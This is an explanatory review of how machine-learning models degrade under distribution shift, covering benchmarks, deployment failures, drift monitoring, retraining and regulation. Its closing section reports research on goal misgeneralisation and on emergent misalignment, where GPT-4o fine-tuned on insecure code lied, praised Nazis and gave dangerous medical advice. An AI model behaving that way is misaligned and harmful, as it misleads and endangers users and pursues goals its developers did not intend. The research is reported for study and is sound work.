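In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the same tissue images to retrain the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks for several lengths of time. For almost every network, the versions that did slightly better on the original hospitals did worse on the new one. Earlier studies had missed this because they compared only fully trained models and pooled networks whose overall accuracy at the new hospital differed for other reasons. Teney and colleagues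 found similar reversals on four of five further datasets.

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relationship between accuracy on old and new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models learned to recognise handwritten digits whose colour was a clue to the answer, and the clue became less reliable in the test. When few training labels were wrong, models that were more accurate on the old data were also more accurate on the new, but when many were wrong, they were less accurate. Satellite images with wrong labels gave the same reversal, but it disappeared when the researchers stopped training before the models had memorised the labels.

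Models that are more accurate on familiar data can also be more accurate on new data overall, yet less accurate on a large part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to find abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. The researchers then searched for images that would make this correlation as low as possible, and found 55,000 on which it was −0.60.

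These figures are compatible because a small group of images can determine which model is more accurate overall. Suppose 77% of images are in the selected group. If model A gets 70% of the selected images right and 50% of the rest, while model B gets 68% and 80%, then B is more accurate overall, by 71% to 65%, even though it is less accurate on the larger group.

Because the search looked for this pattern, the result doesn't show that better models do worse on most patients. But chance can't easily explain it, because the negative correlation also held for models not used in the search, while random groups of images kept a positive correlation. The groups with a negative correlation also varied a lot in size. In a dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest group with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the images.

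Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the model that is best on average "could be the worst model" for 6–75% of new data (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). A negative correlation is a weaker result, because it means only that models with higher accuracy on the old data tend to do worse on that part of the new data, and the best one need not come last.

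Newer studies disagree about how general the line is. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. All nine got worse under shift, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the type of shift, and the usual relation between old and new performance still held. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied changes in how much of each class comes from each data source, such as when a hospital supplies more of the sick patients than before. The size of the shift predicted a model's worst-group accuracy afterwards, but its worst-group accuracy before the shift did not. The comparison covered only five training runs, which may have been too similar to reveal a line.

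One explanation is that researchers have mostly tested shifts that leave shortcuts intact. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, prove that under the conditions needed to test whether a model relies on shortcuts, there should not be a strong positive correlation between accuracy before and after the shift, but most popular benchmarks show one. If they are right, the correlation reflects the choice of benchmarks more than what happens in deployment, where a useful shortcut may stop working.

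### What the 91% figure means

These experiments compare two fixed datasets. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) measured how a model's error changes with time since training. It used 32 datasets covering weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital facilities, flight delays at 15 airports and the prices of 11 shares. It paired each dataset with each of four standard types of model and simulated 20,000 deployments per pair. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data ending on a random date, tested it after a random delay, and divided its mean squared error on that test by its error at the time of training.

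Vela and colleagues found that models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of dataset and model. They left out any dataset in which the outcome changed abruptly. People sometimes misquote the 91% as the share of deployed AI systems that fail, or as the share of accuracy that models lose. The 32 datasets aren't a representative sample of deployed systems, and the paper doesn't say how much worse a model had to get to count.

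Some models stayed accurate for years, others got steadily worse, and one neural network did well for about a year before its errors rose sharply. In some cases the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, so a check of average accuracy would have missed the problem.

Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data, because different models aged differently on the same dataset. Their result shows that the choice of model matters, but not that a model can age without a shift. The expected error of a fixed model can change only if the data distribution changes. That change may be hard to see. If a year of training data contains an unusually mild winter, for instance, the next winter is a shift even if the climate is the same. Models can also respond differently to the same drift. If a share price rises above its training range, a linear model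 can follow it, but a random forest, which averages many decision trees, can't.

### Gradual drift, sudden breaks and seasonal return

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, built a benchmark of tasks in which models train on earlier years and make predictions for later ones. With ordinary training, they got these results:

| Task | Held-out data from training years | Later years | Drop |
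|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 18.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 4.0 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital (AUC × 100) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 9.0 |
| Field of a scientific preprint | 53.8% | 45.9% | 7.8 |

The average drop is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score, although the paper's abstract gives 20%. Yao and colleagues chose only datasets with substantial, gradual declines, so neither figure estimates what a typical model loses. The rows also cover very different periods. The portrait model was trained on photos from 1930–1969 and tested on more than four decades of later photos, as fashions changed, while the model that predicts deaths in hospital lost a similar amount within about six years.

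Even in these datasets, accuracy didn't always fall steadily. The portrait models did better on photos from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, so a model whose accuracy is falling may later recover without retraining.

Accuracy can also recover because of regular cycles. In some of the hospital and flight models that Vela and colleagues tested, errors rose and fell once a year, although the data showed no obvious seasons. When they trained a weather model on only three months of data, the cycle in its errors became stronger and its worst errors larger. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of industrial data, includes a model of cooking times whose accuracy drops sharply at certain times of day. On the benchmark's insurance and housing data, accuracy declines gradually instead.

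An annual average can hide whether a model loses accuracy gradually, suddenly or seasonally. Suppose one model loses a percentage point every month, a second loses 12 points at once in July, and a third loses 12 points for the winter half of each year and regains them for the summer half. All three lose about 6 points on average over the first year. After that, the first keeps getting worse, the second stays 12 points down, and the third repeats its seasonal cycle.

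Comparing a model's earlier and later accuracy can also misstate the loss from distribution shift. In the *TabReD* data on loan defaults, errors fell over time even though the distribution was moving away from the training data. The cases had probably become easier to predict, and a model trained on the newer cases would have done better still. The gap in accuracy between the old model and one trained on new data is a better measure of the loss, and Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used it to compare seasons.

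A large shift in the inputs may not reduce a model's accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes four datasets, on hospital readmissions, bank marketing, credit defaults and the US census, in which standard detectors could easily tell the new inputs from the old, but accuracy hardly fell. Accuracy falls only when the model gets a larger share of cases wrong, and these shifts mostly changed the mix of cases it got right. For example, if a bank's customers become older, a model that is equally accurate at every age will be as accurate as before.

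A change of topic can reduce a model's performance more than the passage of time. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested a fake-news detector on later articles and found almost no loss, but on articles about new topics the detector's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.81. F1 combines the share of fake articles that the detector catches with the share of flagged articles that are fake.

Much of that fall came from label shift, because fake articles were rarer in the new data. Suppose a detector catches 99% of fake articles and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. If half of all articles are fake, its F1 score is 0.99. If only 2% are fake, about a third of its alarms are false and its F1 score drops to 0.80, even though its error rates on fake and real articles haven't changed. Average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks articles regardless of its alarm threshold, fell only from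 0.9995 to 0.9475 on the new data. The detector still ranked articles well but needed a new threshold.

### Three deployments and what went wrong

Benchmarks can isolate a shift, but failures in real use usually have several possible causes. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) lists sepsis detectors and home-price models among the systems that have done much worse in use than in testing. Google's attempt to track influenza is an older example.

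Google Flu Trends estimated the number of flu cases from people's searches. According to Yao and colleagues, it worked remarkably well in 2008 but predicted double the true incidence in 2013. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011, and gave two main explanations. The first is concept drift that Google itself caused, because changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, changed what people typed. The second is that Google had picked the search terms from about 50 million candidates to fit only 1,152 data points, so some terms probably matched the flu season by coincidence. This flaw was present from the start but only became visible in a later winter.

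The health-records company Epic sells a model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

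Differences between hospitals may explain some of this gap, but Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later found that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without sepsis 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when they counted just the predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as the skin-cancer network relied on surgical ink, and retraining on newer data wouldn't remove that shortcut.

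*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The Michigan hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. Distribution shift explains the rise in alerts, because the mix of patients had changed within weeks. It's less clear how much accuracy the model lost, since the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been right.

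The home-price case is the hardest to diagnose. In November 2021 the property company Zillow announced that it would stop buying and reselling homes, after writing down the value of the homes it owned by about $300 million. Its chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, which had risen unusually fast during the pandemic. Distribution shift could explain the loss, but a company that bases its offers on a model can lose money without a shift, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose the model's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of $20,000, and owners who know the true value sell only when the offer exceeds it. The company then overpays by about $16,000 per home. The public evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

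### Language models with a cut-off date

A large language model's training data end at some date, its knowledge cut-off. After that, the model becomes outdated in two ways. The answers to some questions change, such as who leads a country, which is called concept drift. The inputs also change, because people start asking about events, products and words that didn't exist before. In 2021, Angeliki Lazaridou and others found that language models predict text from after their training period less well, and that the gap grows with time. Making the model larger did not solve the problem.

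How quickly a model's answers go out of date depends on the question. If 10% of a certain kind of fact changes each year, a model that got them all right at its training cut-off will get about 90% right after one year, 81% after two and 73% after three. Its answers about arithmetic or ancient history rarely become wrong, so a general test may show little decline even when its answers about current prices or laws are mostly wrong.

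A model's knowledge may also be older than its stated cut-off. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues compared how well models predicted successive versions of the same Wikipedia pages. The version a model predicted best was often from well before its cut-off, partly because recent collections of web pages contain many old copies. If a fact changed a month before the cut-off, the training data may contain thousands of documents with the old version and only a few with the new one.

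Developers can give a model newer information without retraining it by letting it search the web or a database before it answers, a method called retrieval. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 600 questions, many with answers that change over time. Putting search results in the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, by nearly 50 percentage points under strict grading. The questions were chosen to be hard for a model without search, so the gain on everyday questions would be smaller.

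Retrieval corrects an outdated answer only if the model searches when it needs to, finds a current source, and uses that source over what it learned in training. If these steps succeed 90%, 90% and 95% of the time, retrieval corrects about 77% of outdated answers. With 20 outdated answers in every 100, that would leave about 5. The first step may be the hardest to improve, because a model with no information about a change has little to prompt a search for it. For example, a coding agent that writes a command since removed from a software library may detect the error only if it runs the program.

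## Can a deployed model's decline be detected and corrected?

People who run a deployed model may want to know whether its inputs have changed, whether its accuracy has fallen, or whether to trust a particular prediction. These questions need different methods because their answers can differ. For example, a demand forecast may be unreliable on an unusually hot day even though neither the distribution of temperatures nor the model's average accuracy has changed.

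### Have the inputs changed?

A two-sample test compares recent inputs with a reference sample, usually from the training period. It gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of days below each temperature in the two samples and uses the largest gap. Two-sample tests on inputs don't require outcomes, so engineers can run them every day.

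Daily testing can produce many false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. One of the detectors, the population stability index, is common in credit scoring. It sorts each input's values into bins and measures how much the share in each bin has changed. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, but on fewer than two days with 200. With ten equal bins and a large reference sample, the index averages about $9/n$ for $n$ new cases even if nothing has changed. For 50 cases that is 0.18, just below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, and any of the 14 inputs could cross it.

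Any test raises more false alarms when it runs on many inputs. With a 5% false-alarm rate per input and 14 independent inputs, at least one false alarm occurs on 51% of days. Dividing the 5% by the number of inputs fixes this but makes real changes harder to detect. Very large samples can make a test too sensitive. With a million recent cases and a much larger reference sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm over a gap of about 0.14 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions, which is probably too small to matter.

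*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that monitoring the inputs gives no signal under pure concept drift, when $p(y\mid x)$ changes and $p(x)$ doesn't. If German households buy air conditioners, a test on temperatures finds nothing unusual while the demand forecast gets worse.

Input tests also raise alarms over harmless changes. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found that 190 of 428 inputs in a fraud dataset had shifted significantly, but models didn't consistently get worse. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), an input test flagged 43% of the periods in one harmless condition but only 13% in a condition that severely degraded the model.

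### Has accuracy fallen?

The direct way to detect a decline is to compare predictions with outcomes as the outcomes arrive. For example, the detector ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors and raises an alarm if the average error in the newer part differs from that in the older part by more than chance would explain.

Outcomes can take a long time to arrive. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, mention fraud that is discovered only through a later chargeback and loans that default months after the decision. A monitor also needs enough outcomes. A simple test needs about 820 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 20 outcomes a day, that takes about six weeks, in addition to the wait for each outcome to arrive.

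A deployed model can make more errors without being out of date. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) describes a case in which the outcomes become noisier but the best possible model stays the same. Every model then makes more errors, and retraining from scratch only discards useful knowledge.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that without assumptions about the shift, no method can estimate every classifier's accuracy from new inputs alone. Even complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs is enough only if that knowledge and the assumptions together determine the new $p(y\mid x)$.

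Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have an infection. A model flags 90% of the infected patients and 10% of the others, so it is right 90% of the time and flags 26% of all patients. Later it flags 50% of all patients.

| Assumption | Reasoning | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Flags are still right 69% of the time, and non-flags 97% | 83% |
| Label shift | Half of patients are now infected, and the model still classifies 90% of each group correctly | 90% |
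| Concept drift | The old data say nothing about the new relation | Anything from 0% to 100% |

The hospital can't tell from the flags which row applies.

Some methods still estimate accuracy well on common benchmarks. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out cases above it equals the model's known accuracy. They then use the share of new cases above the same threshold to estimate the model's accuracy on those cases. Across many image and text datasets, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, though their theorem implies that the method must fail for some shifts.

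Leest and colleagues show what happens when the assumption is wrong. They used a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service, and simulated a real fall in listening and a data fault that recorded zero activity for half of the customers. They then estimated the model's F1 score by reweighting, which assumes that the customers have changed, and by optimal transport, which, as used here, assumes that only the records have. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

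| What happened | Assume the score is unchanged | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption held, and otherwise did worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues recommend directly recording faults in the data pipeline, then reproducing them on old cases with known outcomes. In tests with simulated faults, this generally improved the estimates.

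### Is this case unfamiliar?

Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a score for how unlike the training data it is. The simplest score is the model's confidence, but a model can be confidently wrong. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training average, taking correlations into account. Suppose temperature and humidity have a correlation of 0.9. A day on which both are 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of about 1.5. If humidity is 1.5 standard deviations below average instead, the distance is about 6.7, although each reading is equally ordinary on its own.

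A third method is to train several models on the same data from different random starts and measure how much they disagree. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image networks, for example, had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs but diverged on pixelated ones. Disagreement is a useful warning, but models can agree and still be wrong. Decision trees trained only on days up to 30 °C all predict roughly the same demand at 40 °C, because their predictions level off above the temperatures they were trained on.

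Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, used disagreement to test whole batches of cases. Their method, D3M, draws many alternative sets of predictions for a batch from one trained network. The batch's score is the largest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the network's main predictions. D3M scores batches of familiar data in the same way, then raises an alarm if a new batch scores higher than 90% of them.

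They compared it with other methods on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. These are the shares of 50-case batches that triggered an alarm, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%:

| Method | Heart disease, other hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Tissue images, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to tell old inputs from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Mahalanobis distance (relative version) | 66% | 4% | 89% |
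| Ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The methods based on disagreement were the most consistent, and only they detected the subtle change in the photographs. D3M's results on heart disease had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. D3M's advantage over Detectron is practical, since once deployed it needs neither the original training data nor further training.

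Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. After training on data from before 2018, the model lost almost no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on older ones, accuracy fell and every method detected the shift. But D3M uses only inputs, so it can't detect a change in how the same inputs relate to the outcome.

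### Prediction intervals that adjust to their misses

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to any model's predictions. Suppose a grid operator has forecasts of electricity demand for 99 past days that weren't in the training data, and ranks their errors by size. If the next day comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error. An interval that extends that far on either side of the forecast will contain the true demand 90% of the time.

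Shift breaks this guarantee, because new errors may be larger than old ones. Reweighting the past errors can restore it, but only under covariate shift and with an accurate density ratio. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid both requirements by adjusting the intervals after every outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate used to set the interval at step $t$. The update is

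$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\gamma=0.05$ and a starting value of 0.1, one step gives:

- After a miss, $0.1+0.05\,(0.1-1)=0.055$. The next interval uses the 94.5th percentile of past errors instead of the 90th, so it is wider.
- After a hit, $0.1+0.05\,(0.1-0)=0.105$. The next interval is slightly narrower.

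One miss cancels nine hits, so $\alpha_t$ can stay near the same level only if about one outcome in ten is a miss. It can't drift away forever either. Once it falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, which pushes $\alpha_t$ back up. Once it rises above 1, the interval is empty and always misses. The total change in $\alpha_t$ over $T$ steps is $\gamma T$ times the gap between the target and the actual miss rate, $m_T$. If the starting value is at most 0.5, it follows that

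$$|m_T-\alpha|=\frac{|\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1|}{\gamma T}\le\frac{1+\gamma-\alpha_1}{\gamma T}$$

With these numbers, the right-hand side is $19/T$. Over 1,000 days, the miss rate must be between 8.1% and 11.9%, whatever happens to the data. Over 100 days, it could be anything up to 29%.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. It doesn't ensure that any particular interval has a 90% chance of being right, and the misses may fall on the days that matter most. Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma=0.005$ in their experiments. With that value, starting from 0.1, the method could miss 23 days in a row before its interval became infinite, long enough to fail throughout a heatwave. With $\gamma=0.05$, it could miss only three days in a row, but the operator would then get an infinite interval, which contains every possible level of demand. The method also needs each outcome before the next prediction,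 so delayed outcomes weaken it.

Adaptive conformal inference can still be useful. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the volatility of 12 stocks, and its coverage stayed close to the 90% target on all of them. Intervals without the adaptive adjustment clearly missed the target on four, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds on coverage over shorter periods that don't require knowing the size of the shift in advance.

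### Correcting a model without new outcomes

Under covariate shift, developers can retrain on old examples weighted by the density ratio, but uneven weights $w$ reduce the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. Suppose 50 of 1,000 old examples come from hot days, which now make up half of all cases. Each hot day gets a weight of 10 and each other day about 0.53, so the effective sample size is only about 190. Developers often limit this loss by capping large weights, which makes the model less noisy but more biased. In this example, a cap of 3 raises the effective sample size to about 590 but reduces hot days from 50% to 23% of the weighted data.

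Test-time adaptation updates the model on new inputs as they arrive. One common method adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. This can help if a camera has become blurry but the objects in its images can still be told apart. It can also fail badly, because a model that confidently puts every image in the same class satisfies the objective perfectly.

*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) warns that good results often come from mild tests, in which each batch has one kind of shift and a random mix of classes. After deployment, a model may face several kinds of shift at once, images that arrive one at a time, and class frequencies that keep changing.

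Recent gains from test-time adaptation vary widely. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) tries to remove features with no causal link to the answer. Compared with earlier methods that don't retrain the network, it improved results by 15% on toxic comments but by only 1.7% on artistic versions of familiar objects. *GOALPOST* (2026) tested adaptation in world models used for planning. Adaptation raised one model's success rate by 10.7 to 13.3 percentage points when images were blurry, darker or partly recoloured. Four versions of another model gained only 3.6 to 4.7 points.

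### How much old data to keep

Retraining on new outcomes can also correct concept drift, but developers have to decide how far back the training data should go. Recent data are the most relevant, but there are few of them.

Suppose that demand at a given temperature rises by $\delta=5$ megawatts a day as households buy air conditioners, and that daily demand also varies at random with a standard deviation of $\sigma=1{,}000$ megawatts. An operator estimates today's level by averaging the last $n$ days, after adjusting for temperature. The average is about $\delta n/2$ too low, because its data are on average $n/2$ days old. Its random error has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The expected squared error is therefore about

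$$\frac{\delta^2n^2}{4}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

which is smallest at $n=(2\sigma^2/\delta^2)^{1/3}$, or 43 days.

| Days of data | Error from old data (MW) | Random error (MW) | Combined error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 316 | 317 |
| 43 | 108 | 152 | 187 |
| 365 | 913 | 52 | 914 |

If demand rose twice as fast, the best window would be about 27 days. After a sudden break, the best window contains only data from after the break, even if there is very little of it.

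Training on a short window causes forgetting. On 1 May, the last 43 days include no heatwave, so a model trained only on them has to extrapolate in July, even if its predecessor was trained on many hot summers. Neural networks can also forget when developers continue training them on new data alone, because the updates overwrite weights needed for older cases. A common remedy is to mix some old examples into the new data. Another is to estimate the shape of the temperature curve from a long record and its current level from a short one. That works here because only the level is drifting, but it would fail if air conditioning also made the curve steeper.

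### When to retrain

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the timing as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of mistakes. In a simple version, retraining costs $R$, and the daily cost of mistakes rises by $c$ each day until the next retraining. Retraining every $T$ days costs $R/T+cT/2$ per day on average, which is lowest at $T=\sqrt{2R/c}$. If retraining costs \$10,000 and $c$ is \$50, the best interval is 20 days.

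A drift detector could in principle do better than a fixed schedule by triggering retraining only when necessary. Dasari compared the two in 3,933 simulated runs, each with a limited number of retrainings. The table shows average accuracy on artificial data after the drift, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| When the model retrains | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
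|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN raises an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The threshold used up most of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the drift began. ADWIN rarely triggered retraining under gradual drift, because the contrast between older and newer errors was seldom sharp enough. The threshold's advantage under recurring drift wasn't statistically significant.

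The design somewhat favoured the fixed schedule. Drift always came halfway through, when the schedule still had about half of its retrainings left, and the limit on retraining made false alarms more harmful to the trigger. But the schedule also did best on real network-intrusion and loan data, though Dasari had only three versions of each.

When the model also made a small update after every case, all the retraining policies, including never retraining, ended within about 1.5 percentage points of one another on each dataset. On the loan data, scheduled retraining did slightly worse than none (70.2% against 71.5%), because each retraining used a small recent sample and discarded what the model had learned earlier. These results are for a linear model that receives every outcome immediately, so they may not hold for large networks or when outcomes arrive late.

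Vaquet and Hinder also studied models that update continually, resetting them whenever a detector raised an alarm. Resetting clearly helped when the drift reversed the correct answers, because the old knowledge was harmful. Under mild drift, even using a perfect detector worked about as well as using none. In 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, more false alarms were associated with more errors.

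A detector seems most useful for large, sudden changes, while frequent small updates or scheduled retraining can handle slow ones. Retraining still needs data on the new conditions. If the model's own decisions change the data, repeated retraining may not converge, and a policy that makes unusual mistakes may need an expert to correct it, as in DAgger.

### What the law requires

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued nonbinding draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. In it, the FDA warns that performance "may change or degrade over time" and advises that manufacturers should generally have a monitoring plan, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA was still considering comments on the draft.

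Firmer rules apply to updates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application and later make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that companies must carry out the changes exactly as planned. A plan can cover routine retraining, but an unexpected shift may require a change the plan doesn't include.

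The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 72 (2024) requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, but it is unclear how far this duty already applies. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as some biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

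The regulation did not postpone Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for many regulated products. But the regulation did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that the duty doesn't yet apply to anything. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template.

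## Does safety training hold in situations unlike the training?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, tell the truth and stay within the limits of a task. Like other training, this safety training fits a model to examples, so a model that behaves well in familiar situations may not behave well in unfamiliar ones.

In most of the failures described so far, a system lost competence when conditions changed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent but pursues something other than what its developers intended. They argue that this may be more dangerous than the accidents an incompetent agent causes, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

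### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a simple video game, to demonstrate the problem. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

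In training, "get the coin" and "move right" earned the same reward on every level. More levels of the same kind could not have distinguished the two goals, just as electricity data from days below 30 °C can't distinguish two curves that differ only above that temperature. Which goal the agent learned depended on the learning method, and moving right seems to have been easier to learn.

A simple success rate can hide this failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the randomly placed coin on 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it on 55.50%. Coins often lie on the way to the end of the level, so an agent that ignores them still picks up many by accident.

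Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random on just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins everywhere else. The training data therefore need enough situations in which the two goals conflict, but don't have to cover every situation.

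*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent with the wrong goal can be nearly optimal in training if situations where that goal leads it astray are rare enough. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, and the coin is somewhere other than the right end on only one level in 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the possible reward. The paper also proves that training mainly on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score is more robust.

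Developers may not know which goals their training has failed to separate. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was correct, but the agent could earn it by pursuing either the colour or the shape.

The word "goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent wants anything. Under the formal definition, an agent has a goal in the new environment if its actions there look more like those of a policy that optimises some reward than those of an unoptimised policy.

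### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior far outside that task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The answers didn't mention the security flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

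*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment. Because a reward is only a single number per answer, this suggests the training strengthened something the model had already learned.

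They argue that this was a kind of character, or persona. They used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, and found one associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The web documents most closely linked to these features included many stories about villains.

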